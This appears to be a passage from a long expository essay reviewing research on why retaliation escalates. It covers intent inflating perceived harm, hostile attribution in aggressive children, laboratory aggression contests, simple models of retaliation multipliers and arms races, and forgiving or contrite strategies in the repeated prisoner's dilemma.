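People who think a harm was deliberate also tend to think it did more damage, as Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske (2013) showed in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*. In one of their experiments, described in Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment cut his employees' pay. Those who read that he had done it on purpose rated the harm 39% higher than those who read that it was a mistake.

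In the other experiment, 55 people read about a man who diverted a river and caused a water shortage, either by accident or deliberately. They then briefly saw an itemised list of the damage and estimated the total, which was actually $2,862. The average estimate was $2,753 among people who read that it was an accident and $5,120 among those who read that it was deliberate.

The river experiment is particularly useful because it used dollars, which make it possible to measure the size of the error in a way that points on a rating scale do not. Someone who misjudged his loss this badly and tried to recover exactly that loss would demand nearly 1.8 times the true amount. But the participants saw the figures only briefly, and the loss was not theirs. A victim with time to check the bills might estimate the loss more accurately.

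A deliberate harm may also actually be worse than an accidental one, because it can carry an insult. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* raises this possibility to explain why judges and attorneys also rated intentional harms as greater. The insult could justify rating the harm to the executive's employees higher, but it can't explain getting a sum wrong.

Ames and Fiske attribute the error to a wish to blame, because that wish accounted for the whole effect in their statistical analysis. The effect persisted even when they gave people incentives to be accurate. Their follow-up, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, adapted methods from animal research to measure the wish more directly, by how hard people tried to blame and how long they kept trying.

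If perceived intent makes harm seem this much worse, victims should see more harm than perpetrators whenever they see more intent. But in McCarthy and colleagues' registered report, people who read the same story disagreed about intent yet rated the harm similarly. The most likely reason is that Ames and Fiske compared a deliberate act with a clear accident, while McCarthy's two groups disagreed only about how deliberate an openly aggressive act was. The effect may therefore matter most in cases like Ned's, where one side sees an attack and the other sees nothing.

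Pain may depend on whether the person causing it meant to. In Gray and Wegner's *The Sting of Intentional Pain* (2008), 43 people received electric shocks to the wrist at a voltage that each had found very uncomfortable. A partner in the next room, who was working for the researchers, chose whether they got a shock or compared two musical tones. In one condition the partner chose the shock. In the other, the partner chose the tones, but participants knew that the equipment secretly reversed the choice and gave them a shock instead.

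The two groups rated practice shocks about the same. Once the partner was choosing, people rated the discomfort of intended shocks at 3.62 on a seven-point scale and that of unintended ones at 3.00, which converts to a *d* of roughly 0.7. Unintended shocks became less uncomfortable during the session, as repeated pain usually does, but intended ones did not.

The study was small, and the result was only moderately strong (*p* = .03). In the unintended condition, the partner had also tried to spare the participant, so those shocks may have hurt less because the partner seemed kind, rather than the intended shocks hurting more because the partner seemed malicious. Either way, the same voltage hurt more when the partner had chosen to inflict it. A person who mistakes a series of accidental knocks for deliberate ones may therefore keep hurting when they would otherwise have got used to them.

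Intent also affects how much punishment people want. In *When empathy leads to aggression*, support for punishment averaged 54.5 for deliberately hurting a person, 37.1 for deliberate aggression against an object, and 21.4 for hurting a person by accident. People wanted harsher punishment for deliberate aggression against an object than for an accident that hurt somebody. A victim who thinks a harm was deliberate has two reasons to hit back harder, because the harm seems larger and seems to deserve more than an equal response.

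### Training people to see less hostility

If hostile attribution causes aggression, teaching people to see less hostility should make them less aggressive. Dodge's first attempt to help aggressive boys, in the 1970s, was based on a slightly different idea, that they might be unable to see things from another person's point of view. He used video cameras to show a group of 12-year-olds what other children saw during real encounters, but a randomised trial found no effect on their behaviour.

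Later programmes worked on how children interpret each other's motives, typically by having small groups discuss ambiguous provocations and look for signs that the other child had meant no harm. Dodge and colleagues cite a 1993 trial by Hudley and Graham in which such training reduced aggression among African American boys. They also cite Fast Track, a much larger programme for aggressive six-year-olds, which reduced both hostile attribution and later delinquency. The change in attribution statistically accounted for some of the change in behaviour. But Fast Track had several components and also drew on research into parenting and schoolwork, so the children may have become less suspicious because their lives had improved in other ways.

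A narrower kind of training gives a cleaner test by repeatedly showing people ambiguous faces or stories and teaching them to choose the kinder interpretation. *The Effects of Cognitive Bias Modification on Hostile Interpretation Bias* (AlMoghrabi, Verhoef and colleagues, 2024) combined 16 randomised studies of this method, with 1,449 participants in total. The training made interpretations less hostile (*d* = −0.62) and appeared to reduce aggression slightly (*d* = −0.28).

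The reduction in aggression was reliable only when participants reported on themselves, and people who have spent an hour learning to see kindness in faces can guess what result the researchers want. On other measures the effect was small, and it fell to zero when the reviewers left out one study with an exceptionally large result. The reviewers concluded that there is too little evidence to use the method as a treatment for aggression.

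Despite this result, beliefs about intent may still affect retaliation. The training reliably changed interpretations only on tests that resembled the training, so people may have left the laboratory as suspicious as they came. Hiemstra, Orobio De Castro and Thomaes (2019), in *Reducing Aggressive Children's Hostile Attributions*, suggest that the habit of seeing hostile intent may be especially hard to change in children referred to clinics, many of whom have a long history of bad experiences with other people.

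The puzzle experiment remains the better evidence of causation, but it supports a more modest claim, that telling a boy a harm was deliberate makes him more likely to retaliate on that occasion. It is much less certain whether a lasting habit of suspicion makes children chronically aggressive.

### When a hostile reading is accurate

A child who expects hostility may be right. Most of the studies can't rule this out because they use invented stories, such as one about spilled milk, in which there is no fact about whether the spill was deliberate. They show that aggressive children are more suspicious than other children, but the other children may be too trusting.

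When actors in a video play out a definite intention, a viewer's judgment of that intention can be right or wrong. In a 1986 study that Dodge describes, aggressive children were better than others at recognising hostile intent and worse at recognising kind intent. Anyone who guesses "hostile" more often will be right more often when the act is hostile and wrong more often when it isn't, without being any more perceptive. Dodge nevertheless takes the result as a sign that aggressive children are good at detecting hostility.

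Assuming that an ambiguous act is hostile can be sensible even when the assumption is usually wrong. Dodge recalls tapping a 12-year-old patient on the shoulder from behind on a psychiatric ward. The boy spun round and punched him in the stomach, then apologised when he saw who it was, explaining that "you can't be too careful around here". Suppose one tap in five on that ward came just before a punch. A boy who treated every tap as an attack would be wrong four times out of five, but nobody would catch him off guard, and he might reasonably prefer that to mistaking an attack for a harmless tap.

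The origins of the bias fit this explanation. Physical abuse in early childhood makes it more likely. Lansford and Dodge examined anthropological records of 186 societies and found that those with more experience of war put more pressure on children to defend themselves. Training children in dangerous surroundings to assume the best could leave them worse off unless those surroundings changed too.

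But the bias also applies to people who have given no cause for it. In the puzzle experiment, the rival was a stranger. In Dodge's stories, aggressive boys were more suspicious even of classmates known to be peaceful. These classmates may have been less peaceful towards the aggressive boys than towards everyone else, particularly if the boys had hit them before, but that wouldn't explain the suspicion of a stranger.

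Suspicion can also create the hostility that later justifies it. If a child hits back over an accidental bump, the other child is likely to retaliate, and Dodge argues that the first child then takes this as proof that the bump was deliberate. Ned wrongly thought that his brother Tom meant to touch his shin with his heel, but Tom's later shove was deliberate.

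## What laboratory contests show about provocation and counterattack

The boys in Dodge's puzzle experiment had one chance to retaliate, and their rival never responded. To study retaliation over many rounds, psychologists mostly use the competitive reaction-time task, in which the winner of each round sets the loser's punishment. Players generally set harsher punishments when their opponent does. It is much less clear whether the punishments keep growing when two real people play each other.

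### The contest and its invented opponent

The psychologist Stuart Taylor introduced the task in 1967, using electric shocks. *Effects of Provocation on Emotions and Aggression in Males* (Chermack, Berman and Taylor, 1997) describes a similar version that 54 male students played. The experimenter first found the level at which a shock became unpleasant for the student. The student then learned that he would race someone in the next room to react to a signal. Before each of 21 rounds, he pressed one of ten buttons to choose the shock his opponent would get for losing. Button 10 stood for a shock at the unpleasant level, and each button below it took off another 5% of that level. After the round, a light showed him what his opponent had chosen for him, even if he had won and received no shock.

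The opponent was fictitious, and a fixed schedule made every student lose half the rounds and determined the shocks he received. The opponent's choices averaged 2.5 throughout the game for some students, while for the others the average rose from 2.5 in the first third to 5.5 in the second and 8.5 in the last. The researchers recorded which button the student pressed each time.

Later researchers have mostly replaced the shocks with blasts of noise. *A Biobehavioral Validation of the Taylor Aggression Paradigm in Female Adolescents* describes a version in which girls met an actress before the game and believed they were playing against her. The girls chose how loud and how long each blast would be. In *The influence of the COMT Val158Met polymorphism on prefrontal TDCS effects*, the punishment was a fine of up to one euro.

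### How closely players follow their opponent

The students who faced the increasingly harsh opponent raised their own shocks in each part of the game. Those who faced the mild opponent stayed at about 4 throughout, so the increase came from the provocation, not simply from playing longer. If the two groups were about the same size, the published averages imply that the provoked students reached about 7 in the last part, when their opponent averaged 8.5.

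The students therefore gave the mild opponent stronger shocks than they got from him, and the harsh opponent weaker ones. Takagi's finger-pressers similarly returned too much force after a weak push and too little after a strong one. But on a scale from 1 to 10, anyone who favors the middle buttons will produce this pattern, whatever the shocks feel like. The excess was also smaller than it looks, because button 4 gave a shock only about 12% stronger than the opponent's average.

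In *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014) used data from three of their own studies to examine how closely players matched their opponents' settings from round to round. In two of the studies, the opponent's last setting accounted for about a third or more of the variation in the player's next one. In the third, it accounted for only 13% of the variation in loudness and 16% in duration.

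The higher figures probably exaggerate how closely players follow their opponents. In one of the two studies, the opponent got louder during the game, so a player who got louder for any other reason would have seemed to be following him. In the other, each player lost only five rounds, so a good fit can easily arise by chance. Players respond to what they receive, but most of the variation in their choices comes from something else.

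### What a loud blast means

Much of the dispute over the task is about how to turn a list of settings into a measure of aggression. Researchers have used the first blast, the average loudness, the average duration, loudness multiplied by duration, and the number of very loud blasts, among other scores. Elson and colleagues counted at least 13 scoring methods and applied the ones that could be used with their own data.

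In one study, 84 people played a violent or a nonviolent version of a shooting game before the contest. Those who played the violent version chose both the three loudest and the three quietest settings more often, so the two groups' averages hardly differed. A researcher could have used the same data to report that the violent game made people more aggressive, less aggressive, or neither.

The choice of score matters even more when measuring retaliation. A player's first blast comes before the opponent has done anything, so it can't be retaliation. An average over the whole game mixes that first blast with replies to both soft and loud blasts.

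McCarthy and Elson (2018), in *A Conceptual Review of Lab-Based Aggression Paradigms*, ask whether the blasts are aggressive. By the usual definition, an act is aggressive if the person doing it intends harm and believes the other person wants to avoid it. A player might choose one very loud blast as a warning, or several soft ones as an offer of peace, but a scripted opponent would not respond to either. Other players may guess that they are in a study of aggression and behave as they think the experimenter expects. The blasts also have to be mild for ethical reasons, so players may not consider them harmful.

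Defenders of the task point out that it distinguishes between people expected to differ. Chermack and colleagues cite earlier studies in which it separated psychopathic people from others and detected the effect of alcohol. A more recent paper, *The Independent and Combined Roles of Attentional and Interpretative Biases*, cites work by Warburton and Bushman as evidence that results on the task agree well with real-world aggression.

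That agreement doesn't always appear. In *Both partners' negative emotion drives aggression during couples' conflict*, the average loudness that 104 people chose had almost no relation to how aggressive they said they were (*r* = .10). This may be because the players seemed to find the game more fun than upsetting. On camera, they smiled far more than they showed anger or disgust.

This is a serious weakness in predicting who will commit an assault. It matters less in studying retaliation, where the focus is on how a player responds to what he has just received. But the doubt about motives remains, since a player may reply loudly just because he is in high spirits.

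### Why the usual contest can't produce a spiral

An exchange spirals only if both sides respond. Chermack's students pressed button 4, on average, for an opponent who averaged 2.5. A real opponent who also gave back more than he received would have answered the 4 with something higher, and the shocks might have climbed. The scripted opponent kept averaging 2.5, so the exchange stayed level. In the other condition, the shocks climbed only because the experimenters had programmed the opponent to raise them.

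The maximum setting can also hide increases in punishment. In the version with fines, the opponent took between 60 cents and a euro in the last run, and no player could take more than a euro back. The results therefore can't distinguish a player who wanted to take two euros from one who wanted to take only one. If punishments level off near the maximum, the players may have calmed down, or they may have wanted to take more than the rules allowed.

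Even below the maximum, the numbers on the buttons don't measure how much the harm has grown. Going from button 1 to button 10 in the shock experiment less than doubled the shock. In the couples' game, each step added five decibels, multiplying the sound pressure by about 1.8. Answering a 3 with a 4 therefore meant quite different increases in the two games.

Finally, many versions give players no way to stop. In the couples' game, the winner of every round had to send a blast of at least 75 decibels. The girls' version did allow a setting of zero, or no noise. But as McCarthy and Elson note, players usually can't warn their opponent, propose a compromise or do anything else to calm things down. If the rules require a punishment after every round, we can't tell from continued punishment whether the players hold a grudge.

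### Contests between real people

In *Creating Your Own Hostile Environment*, Anderson, Buckley and Carnagey (2008) replaced the scripted opponent with a second student. The two students were strangers in separate rooms, and each received the punishments the other had chosen. The punishments grew from the early rounds to the later ones.

In the later rounds, each player's punishments depended on how aggressive both players were by temperament, and most of that effect came from how harshly the partner had played early on. An aggressive student seems to have provoked his partner by punishing harshly at the start, and then responded to the hostility he had provoked. He could honestly report that his partner was unpleasant. This would not have happened with a recorded opponent, which would have given him the same punishments as everyone else.

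Couples playing face to face matched each other's noise but did not get louder over their 30 rounds. In *Both partners' negative emotion drives aggression during couples' conflict*, the loudness of each blast was moderately correlated with that of the one before it (*r* = .44). The level rose 46% of the time, fell 39% of the time and otherwise stayed the same, with an average change of less than a tenth of a step. The average blast was 3.7 on a scale of 8 and most couples had plenty of room to go higher, so the scale's maximum doesn't explain the lack of escalation.

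The difference from Anderson's results may arise because couples have to go home together, while strangers in separate rooms never have to see each other again. Seeing the other person may also matter in itself, since most of Takagi's finger-pressers pressed less hard over time when there was no curtain between them. Nobody seems to have run the noise contest with the same pairs both in and out of sight of each other, which would help separate the two explanations.

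Average blast levels can hide much of the change within a pair. *Men's impulsivity underpins gender differences in aggressive behaviour* combines the couples with 29 pairs of friends and models how each player's next blast depends on what both have just done. When one player started to get louder, the other tended at first to reply more softly. If the first player kept getting louder, the second eventually matched the volume, and the first then eased off. The paper compares this to two drivers dazzling each other with their headlights.

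So an escalation could begin in these pairs and then come down again without outside help. In pairs of a man and a woman, the man was far more likely to send the first blast that was loud for that pair, and the woman then matched him. Across all the pairs, the rise and fall averaged only about a sixth of a step in either direction. But pairs that rose and fell at different times would partly cancel each other out in that average, so individual pairs may have swung more widely.

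### A provocation that neither side chose

Ned's first kick was retaliation for an attack that had never happened. Koch, Hernandez-Pena and colleagues (2024) created a similar mistake in *A quasi-experimental study in sibling dyads*, in which 28 pairs of adult brothers or sisters sat in adjoining rooms and played rock-paper-scissors over a computer link. Before each round, each sibling set a fine of 0 to 90 cents that the other would pay for losing. The winner received 50 cents regardless of the fine, so a larger fine hurt the loser without earning the winner any more.

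For 30 rounds, each sibling saw the other's real choices. In the next five rounds, both saw false choices of 30, 50, 50, 60 and 70 cents, which gave each of them reason to think the other had turned hostile. They then saw real choices for another 30 rounds. In interviews afterwards, none of the players said they had doubted that they were playing against their sibling.

Fines rose during the false rounds and were higher still in the 15 real rounds that followed. By then the false information had stopped, but each sibling was receiving real fines from someone who felt provoked. In the last 15 rounds, fines fell but stayed higher than at the start of the game.

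This is about as close as a laboratory has come to the quarrel in the back seat. The quarrel continued after the false choices ended, but it began to die down within 30 rounds, with no apology or explanation. Every pair went through the false rounds, so there was no comparison group to show whether fines would have risen anyway as the game went on. That is less likely because fines had not risen reliably in the 30 rounds before the false choices. The pairs also varied a great deal. In some, both siblings kept their fines low throughout, while in others both kept them high.

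### Punishing the punisher

Economists study chains of retaliation with games in which a punished player can punish back. In *Vendettas*, published in 2014, Friedel Bolle, Jonathan Tan and Daniel Zizzo gave two players each a chance of winning a prize and let them take turns reducing each other's chance. In 60% of cases, the players retaliated until they reached the worst possible outcome. The size of the attacker's gain made little difference.

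Chains of retaliation are less common in some other games. *I Dare You to Punish Me*, a 2012 paper by Katrin Fehl and colleagues, found that people rarely punished each other or got into vendettas when they played a cooperation game in pairs, but often retaliated against punishment in groups that contributed to a common fund. Long chains were especially likely when the first punishment was unjustified or its reason was unclear.

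That last result fits the evidence on hostile attribution, since a punishment with no clear reason looks much like an attack. But a long chain of retaliation doesn't necessarily escalate. In a game like Bolle's, the damage eventually has to stop, however angry the players are, because a player who has lost most of his chance of a prize can't lose much more.

### When a threat prevents a reply

A harsh first move may also frighten the other side into giving way. In *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior?*, Benard, Berg and Mize proposed that this depends on how easily the victim can become more dangerous. One of their examples is a dispute in Corsica in the 1850s. A small man threatened a larger one with a rock and then a knife, and lost both. He left, borrowed a rifle, and came back and shot the larger man.

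In each round of their two experiments, players competed for 50 points and chose whether to challenge or defer. If one challenged and the other deferred, the challenger took all 50. If both deferred, each got 15. If both challenged, they fought, and the winner took 50 while the loser lost 100. At the same time, a player also chose whether to pay for extra strength in that round, which raised his chance of winning a fight from one in two to three in four against an opponent who had not paid. The opponents were simulated, but the players believed they were real.

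When strength cost 75 points, players issued a challenge 46% of the time if their partner had previously challenged them and 58% of the time if the partner had deferred, so aggression had some deterrent effect. When strength cost 25 points, the difference disappeared. Benard and colleagues expected that an even lower price would lead players to take revenge, but at 10 points players were again less likely to challenge an aggressive partner (70%) than a deferential one (85%). The lower price had mainly made players more willing to challenge partners who had deferred.

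The players did prepare for a fight by buying strength. When it cost 25 points in the second experiment, 37% bought it against a partner who had challenged them, compared with 26% against one who had deferred. Benard and colleagues call this escalation, but buying strength only increased a player's capacity to do harm. The harm itself could not grow because a challenge was all or nothing.

The payoffs partly explain why nobody seemed vengeful. When two players of equal strength fought, each lost 25 points on average, while a player who deferred lost nothing. A player who bought extra strength gained an average of 12.5 points from a fight if the opponent had not bought it too, which covered a price of 10 points but not one of 25 or 75. Someone who wanted revenge on a partner who always challenged therefore usually had to give up points to get it. The players also had no insult to avenge, since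 their partners were strangers who had simply played to win.

### Anger, strategy or a misjudged blow

If people escalate because they overestimate the harm done to them, those who feel the most pain should retaliate hardest. Chermack and colleagues asked their students how painful the shocks had been. Students with the harsher opponent received stronger shocks and rated them as more painful. Within each group, however, students who reported more pain had not chosen reliably stronger shocks. With only 54 students and a single rating at the end, the researchers could easily have missed a modest link.

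That experiment offers a little more evidence that players chose shocks strategically. Among students with the mild opponent, those who cared more about winning chose stronger shocks in the later rounds (*r* of about .4). Anderson and colleagues found signs that players punished both out of hostility and for instrumental reasons, that is, to get something other than the other person's suffering.

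The evidence conflicts on whether anger predicts how strongly people attack. How angry or upset Chermack's students said they were did not reliably predict the shocks they chose next. *Both partners' negative emotion drives aggression during couples' conflict* found that when couples could respond at once, their average blast was 3.4 if neither partner's face showed strong anger or disgust and 6.2 if both did. Chermack's students rated their feelings only between blocks of rounds, while cameras recorded the couples' faces within a second of each choice, so the cameras may have caught brief anger that the students' ratings missed.

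A loud blast can make someone both look angry and retaliate, so facial expressions alone don't show that anger caused the louder replies. But the researchers randomly assigned some couples to wait five to fifteen seconds before replying. Among winners who showed strong negative emotion, the average blast was 5.6 without a wait and 3.7 with one. The wait couldn't change how loud the previous blast was, but it could give a player time to calm down. It made no difference to players who weren't upset.

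Misjudged intent probably contributes too, since the siblings raised their fines after choices that neither of them had made. Misjudged size is harder to find in any of these contests because both players use the same numbered scale. The siblings could read each other's fines in cents, and the players in Keysar's games could count what had been taken from them. A student who saw a 2 light up and pressed 4 may have been angry or wanted to win, but he could see that he was giving more than he had received.

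## When biased tit-for-tat becomes a spiral

Blows in a real quarrel don't come with numerical values, as punishments in a laboratory contest do. Simple algebra shows how much misjudgment would turn such a quarrel into a spiral and how much restraint would stop it.

### The per-turn multiplier

Suppose a person feels a harm of size x that they receive as v times x, and a harm of size y that they deliver as p times y. For someone who judges both accurately, v and p are 1. A person who wants to get even picks y so that the two harms feel the same:

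p × y = v × x, and therefore y = (v/p) × x

The per-turn multiplier, k, is the size of a retaliation divided by the size of the act that provoked it, and it equals v/p. If someone perceives the blows he receives as 20% stronger than they are and the blows he gives as 13% weaker, his k is 1.2/0.87, or about 1.38.

The multiplier k rises above 1 only when a person judges harm more severely as a victim than as a perpetrator. A general tendency to exaggerate does not raise it. Someone who feels every blow at double strength, whether she gives it or receives it, has a k of 1 and returns exactly what she received. The same is true of someone who feels every blow at half strength.

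Each time Ned or Tom retaliates, the harm changes by his own multiplier. After one reply from each, it has changed by the product of the two multipliers, so it grows if the product is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. One biased party is therefore not enough to guarantee a spiral. If Ned returns 1.38 times what he gets, Tom can keep the harm level by returning 0.72 times what he gets, because 1.38 × 0.72 is about 1.

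Axelrod gives a Cold War example of such an offset. Richard Betts had recommended that if the Soviet Union mobilised divisions in Eastern Europe, NATO should move one American division for every three Soviet ones, a multiplier of one-third. Even if the Soviet Union had answered each American division with two more of its own, each side's moves would still have become smaller over time.

### How much restraint the finger-pressers would need

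Force in the finger-pressing game grew by 38% per turn. At that rate, a force of 0.25 N reaches about 3.3 N after eight turns (0.25 × 1.38⁸). Shergill and colleagues measured a rise of 3.2 N, which would make the final press about 3.45 N. The two results are close, but this proves little because the 38% comes from the same presses.

The results from people tested alone correctly predict that force will escalate between two people, but they predict a much faster rise than real pairs showed. If the solo participants' joystick matches were perfect, a person pressing with a finger would answer a force of x with 0.53 + 1.49x. Starting from 0.25 N, two such people would press with 0.9 N, then 1.9 N, then 3.3 N. Real pairs took about eight turns to reach the level these two would reach in three. A multiplier measured in one person may therefore not carry over to an exchange between two.

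Axelrod proposed returning only nine-tenths of a tit for a tat in *How to Promote Cooperation*, a chapter of his 1984 book. This works less well when people misjudge the harm, because they can only take nine-tenths of what they felt. For two finger-pressers with a multiplier of 1.38, the force still grows by a factor of 0.9 × 1.38, or 1.24, per turn and reaches about 1.4 N after eight turns. That is less than half of the 3.3 N they would reach without the reduction, but more than five times the force they started with.

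To stop the growth, both players would have to aim for less than about 72% of what they felt. If only one held back, that player would have to aim for about half, to make up for the partner's bias as well as their own, and would feel they were letting the partner get away with half of every blow.

A smaller bias has a noticeable effect only in a long quarrel. At 5% growth per turn, blows take about 14 turns to double in severity, and most quarrels are over by then. The rule also can't start a quarrel, because it only multiplies an earlier harm, real or perceived.

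### Exchanges that grow and then settle

Instead of multiplying each blow by a constant, a person might follow the rule y = a + bx, where x is the force received, y is the force returned, a is a fixed amount, and b is the extra force returned for each extra unit received. Ned's first kick fits this rule with x = 0, so its force was a.

If b is below 1, the exchange settles at the level where each response equals the act it answers. At that level x = a + bx, so x = a/(1 − b). With invented values of a = 1 N and b = 0.6, the level is 2.5 N. An exchange that starts at 10 N falls to 7, 5.2, 4.1, 3.5, 3.1 and 2.8 N. One that starts at 0.25 N climbs to 1.15, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.2 N, and reaches about 2.46 N on the eighth turn. Takagi's pairs behind the curtain settled at a similar level.

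Over its first eight turns, the climbing exchange grows by an average of 33% per turn, close to Shergill's 38%, even though it is about to level off. An average growth rate from a short exchange therefore can't show whether the exchange would have grown without limit. It is more useful to know whether the growth slows as the blows get bigger.

If b is above 1 and a is positive, retaliation grows without limit. If b is above 1 but a is negative, the result depends on the size of the first blow. Take a = −1 and b = 1.5, which might describe people who let small slights pass but overreact to serious injuries. A harm of 1 leads to a retaliation of 0.5, and then to none. A harm of 3 leads to 3.5, then 4.25, then about 5.4. The formula a/(1 − b) now gives a threshold, which is 2 in this case. Quarrels that start below it die out, and those that start above it spiral.

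When the two people have different values of b, the product of the two decides the matter, just as it did with the multipliers.

### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to write equations for the causes of war while he was serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews what became of them. In the model, a country adds arms in reaction to the other side's arms, slows down under the expense of its own, and has a constant term for its grievances. If x and y are the arms of the two countries, then:

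dx/dt = ry − αx + g

dy/dt = sx − βy + h

Here r and s are the strengths of the two reactions (Richardson wrote k and l), α and β are what he called fatigue, and g and h are the grievances. The first country stops changing its arms when ry − αx + g = 0, or x = g/α + (r/α)y. This is the rule a + bx again, with r/α as the slope. The other country's slope is s/β. The arms settle if the product of the slopes is below 1, which means that fatigue must outweigh reaction (αβ > rs).

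The grievances don't appear in this condition. Two countries that are content with each other, so that g and h are negative, can still enter an arms race if they react strongly to each other and their arms have passed a threshold. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness.

*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reproduces the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary that Richardson used to test the model. The combined budgets rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. His fitted line puts the threshold at about £195 million. Spending exceeded it by roughly £4, £10, £20, £44 and £94 million, so the excess about doubled every year.

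The fit is striking, but it and the threshold both come from the same five years of figures. Smith also points out that spending can grow exponentially without either side reacting to the other, for example under pressure from each country's own arms industry. Later studies have found little evidence of stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan seemed to follow one from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down around when both became nuclear powers.

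### Random errors in the prisoner's dilemma

A steady bias pushes every response in the same direction, while random errors partly cancel. If each finger-presser were equally likely to press 1.38 times too hard or 1.38 times too lightly, the force after eight turns would typically be about 2.5 times too high or too low. With the steady bias, it was 13 times too high.

Random errors do a different kind of damage, which is easiest to see in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the game in Axelrod's tournaments. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player always scores more in a round by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors get 1 point each when they could have had 3. When the same players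 meet repeatedly, each can reward cooperation and punish defection, as tit-for-tat does.

Suppose two tit-for-tat players occasionally make mistakes, defecting by accident as often as they cooperate by accident. One accident during mutual cooperation starts the echo in which they take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points per round. The next accident is equally likely to restore cooperation or leave both of them defecting. An accident during mutual defection starts the echo again. In the long run, the players spend a quarter of the rounds cooperating, half taking turns defecting and a quarter both defecting. They each average 3/4 + 5/4 + 1/4, or 2.25 points per round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

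If accidents are rarer, each spell lasts longer, but these proportions don't change, provided the game is long enough. Molander (1985) likewise found in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit-for-tat does drastically worse even when errors are arbitrarily rare.

The result is even worse if accidents only ever turn cooperation into defection. Herrera and Kydd (2024) explain in *Don't Look Back in Anger* that a second accident then leaves both players defecting for good, each earning 1 point a round.

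Tit-for-tat can nevertheless beat other rules when players make errors. Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misperceive any given move, and tit-for-tat still won. A second misperception often ended an echo of retaliation that the first had started, while many of the competing rules were less forgiving and took longer to recover. The result shows only that tit-for-tat handled errors better than the rules it competed against.

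### Forgiving and apologising

Generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation but forgives some defections. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, trace the strategy to Molander and to a 1992 paper by Nowak and Sigmund. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the strategy forgives one defection in three.

One-third is the most a player can forgive before the other player gains by defecting. A player who defects once against a cooperator gets 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. If he then goes back to cooperating and the other player punishes him, he gets 0 instead of 3 in the next round, a loss of 3. With a forgiveness rate of f, his expected loss is 3 × (1 − f), which is at least as large as the gain of 2 as long as f is no more than one-third.

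An accidental defection between two generous players leads to two retaliations on average before one of them forgives. Two strict players keep retaliating until there is another accident.

Contrite tit-for-tat, which Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, relies on apology. Each player keeps track of who is in good standing. A player who defects without provocation loses good standing, while one who defects in justified retaliation keeps it. If Anna defects by accident, Ben defects in the next round to punish her, while she cooperates and doesn't retaliate afterward. Both then cooperate again, and neither is ahead because each has exploited the other once.

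In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) found that contrition restores cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation, while generosity works well against players who haven't adapted to errors. But they studied errors in carrying out a choice. Contrition needs both players to agree about what happened, and Boerlijst and colleagues show that it fails when they don't. If Ben wrongly believes that Anna defected, he punishes her and thinks he is justified. Anna sees an unprovoked defection and punishes him in turn, and each then waits for the other to make amends.

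Herrera and Kydd see the same problem among states. Germany regarded the Russian mobilisation as the start of the First World War, while the Allies thought the war started with the German invasion of Belgium. The two sides agreed on the order of events but not on which event counted as the first attack, so each thought the other owed it an apology.

The rules that did best in Herrera and Kydd's computer tournament did not require the players to agree on who had been wrong. One, called Cooperate After Mutual Punishment, retaliates when the other player exploits it but returns to cooperation once both have defected in the same round. Their historical case is the aftermath of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, when China and the United States punished each other for a limited time and then resumed cooperation without agreeing who had been wrong. This one case can't show that such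 a rule restored cooperation, since both countries had other reasons to reconcile.

This matters for the magnitude gap because the most reliable part of the gap is a disagreement about intent. Tom can't make amends for a kick he doesn't know he gave. Two brothers who disagree about who started the fight would do better to forgive a fixed share of each other's blows, or to stop once both are hurt, than to wait for an apology.

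### Generosity between real players

Van Lange and colleagues tested generosity with 184 people in a game with more than two choices per round. In each of 53 rounds, a participant had ten coins and decided how many to give to a partner, for whom each coin was worth twice as much. The partner was a computer program that began by giving six coins. After that, it gave either what it had last received or one coin more. In some conditions, an error took two coins off a gift in eight rounds. Only the giver learned when this had happened.

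Without errors, people gave the strict partner an average of 7.63 coins and the generous partner 6.77, a difference within the margin of error. With errors, gifts to the strict partner fell to between 4.60 and 5.47 coins, depending on whose gifts the errors affected. Gifts to the generous partner hardly changed, ranging from 6.30 to 6.81. People also thought less of the strict partner when there were errors, even though the researchers had told them in advance that the computer would change some of the gifts.

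Even with errors, gifts generally rose during the game, though more slowly, so the errors did not set off a downward spiral. In an earlier experiment by the same team, with four coins and errors in both directions, the generous partner did not receive more than the strict one. The game also involved giving rather than hurting, and people in Keysar's experiments responded more selfishly to taking than to giving.

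In a follow-up, *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in "Noisy" Situations*, Klapwijk and Van Lange argue that generosity helps because it communicates trust. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with errors. Where the payoffs were high enough to sustain cooperation, the successful players were lenient and did not retaliate for a first defection.

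### What restraint costs

In Van Lange's game, the generous partner, which added a coin, earned about as much as the strict one, averaging 7.97 guilders a round against 7.86. Almost all the benefit went to the participants, who earned about 8.80 guilders a round with a generous partner and 7.72 with a strict one.

Restraint loses more points against a hostile opponent. Against someone who always defects, strict tit-for-tat soon settles at 1 point a round. The generous version averages only two-thirds of a point, because it cooperates a third of the time and gets nothing when it does. The defector's average rises from 1 point to 2.33. That is still less than the 3 points he could have earned by cooperating, which is why Molander concluded that some generosity carries no risk of exploitation. The conclusion assumes an opponent who wants a high score. One who mainly wants to outscore the other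 player will accept 2.33 points to the other's two-thirds.

Axelrod adds that unconditional forgiveness harms other people too, because they then have to deal with a player who has learned that exploitation works. He also advises answering a provocation early, because if several build up, the response may have to be so large that it causes more trouble.

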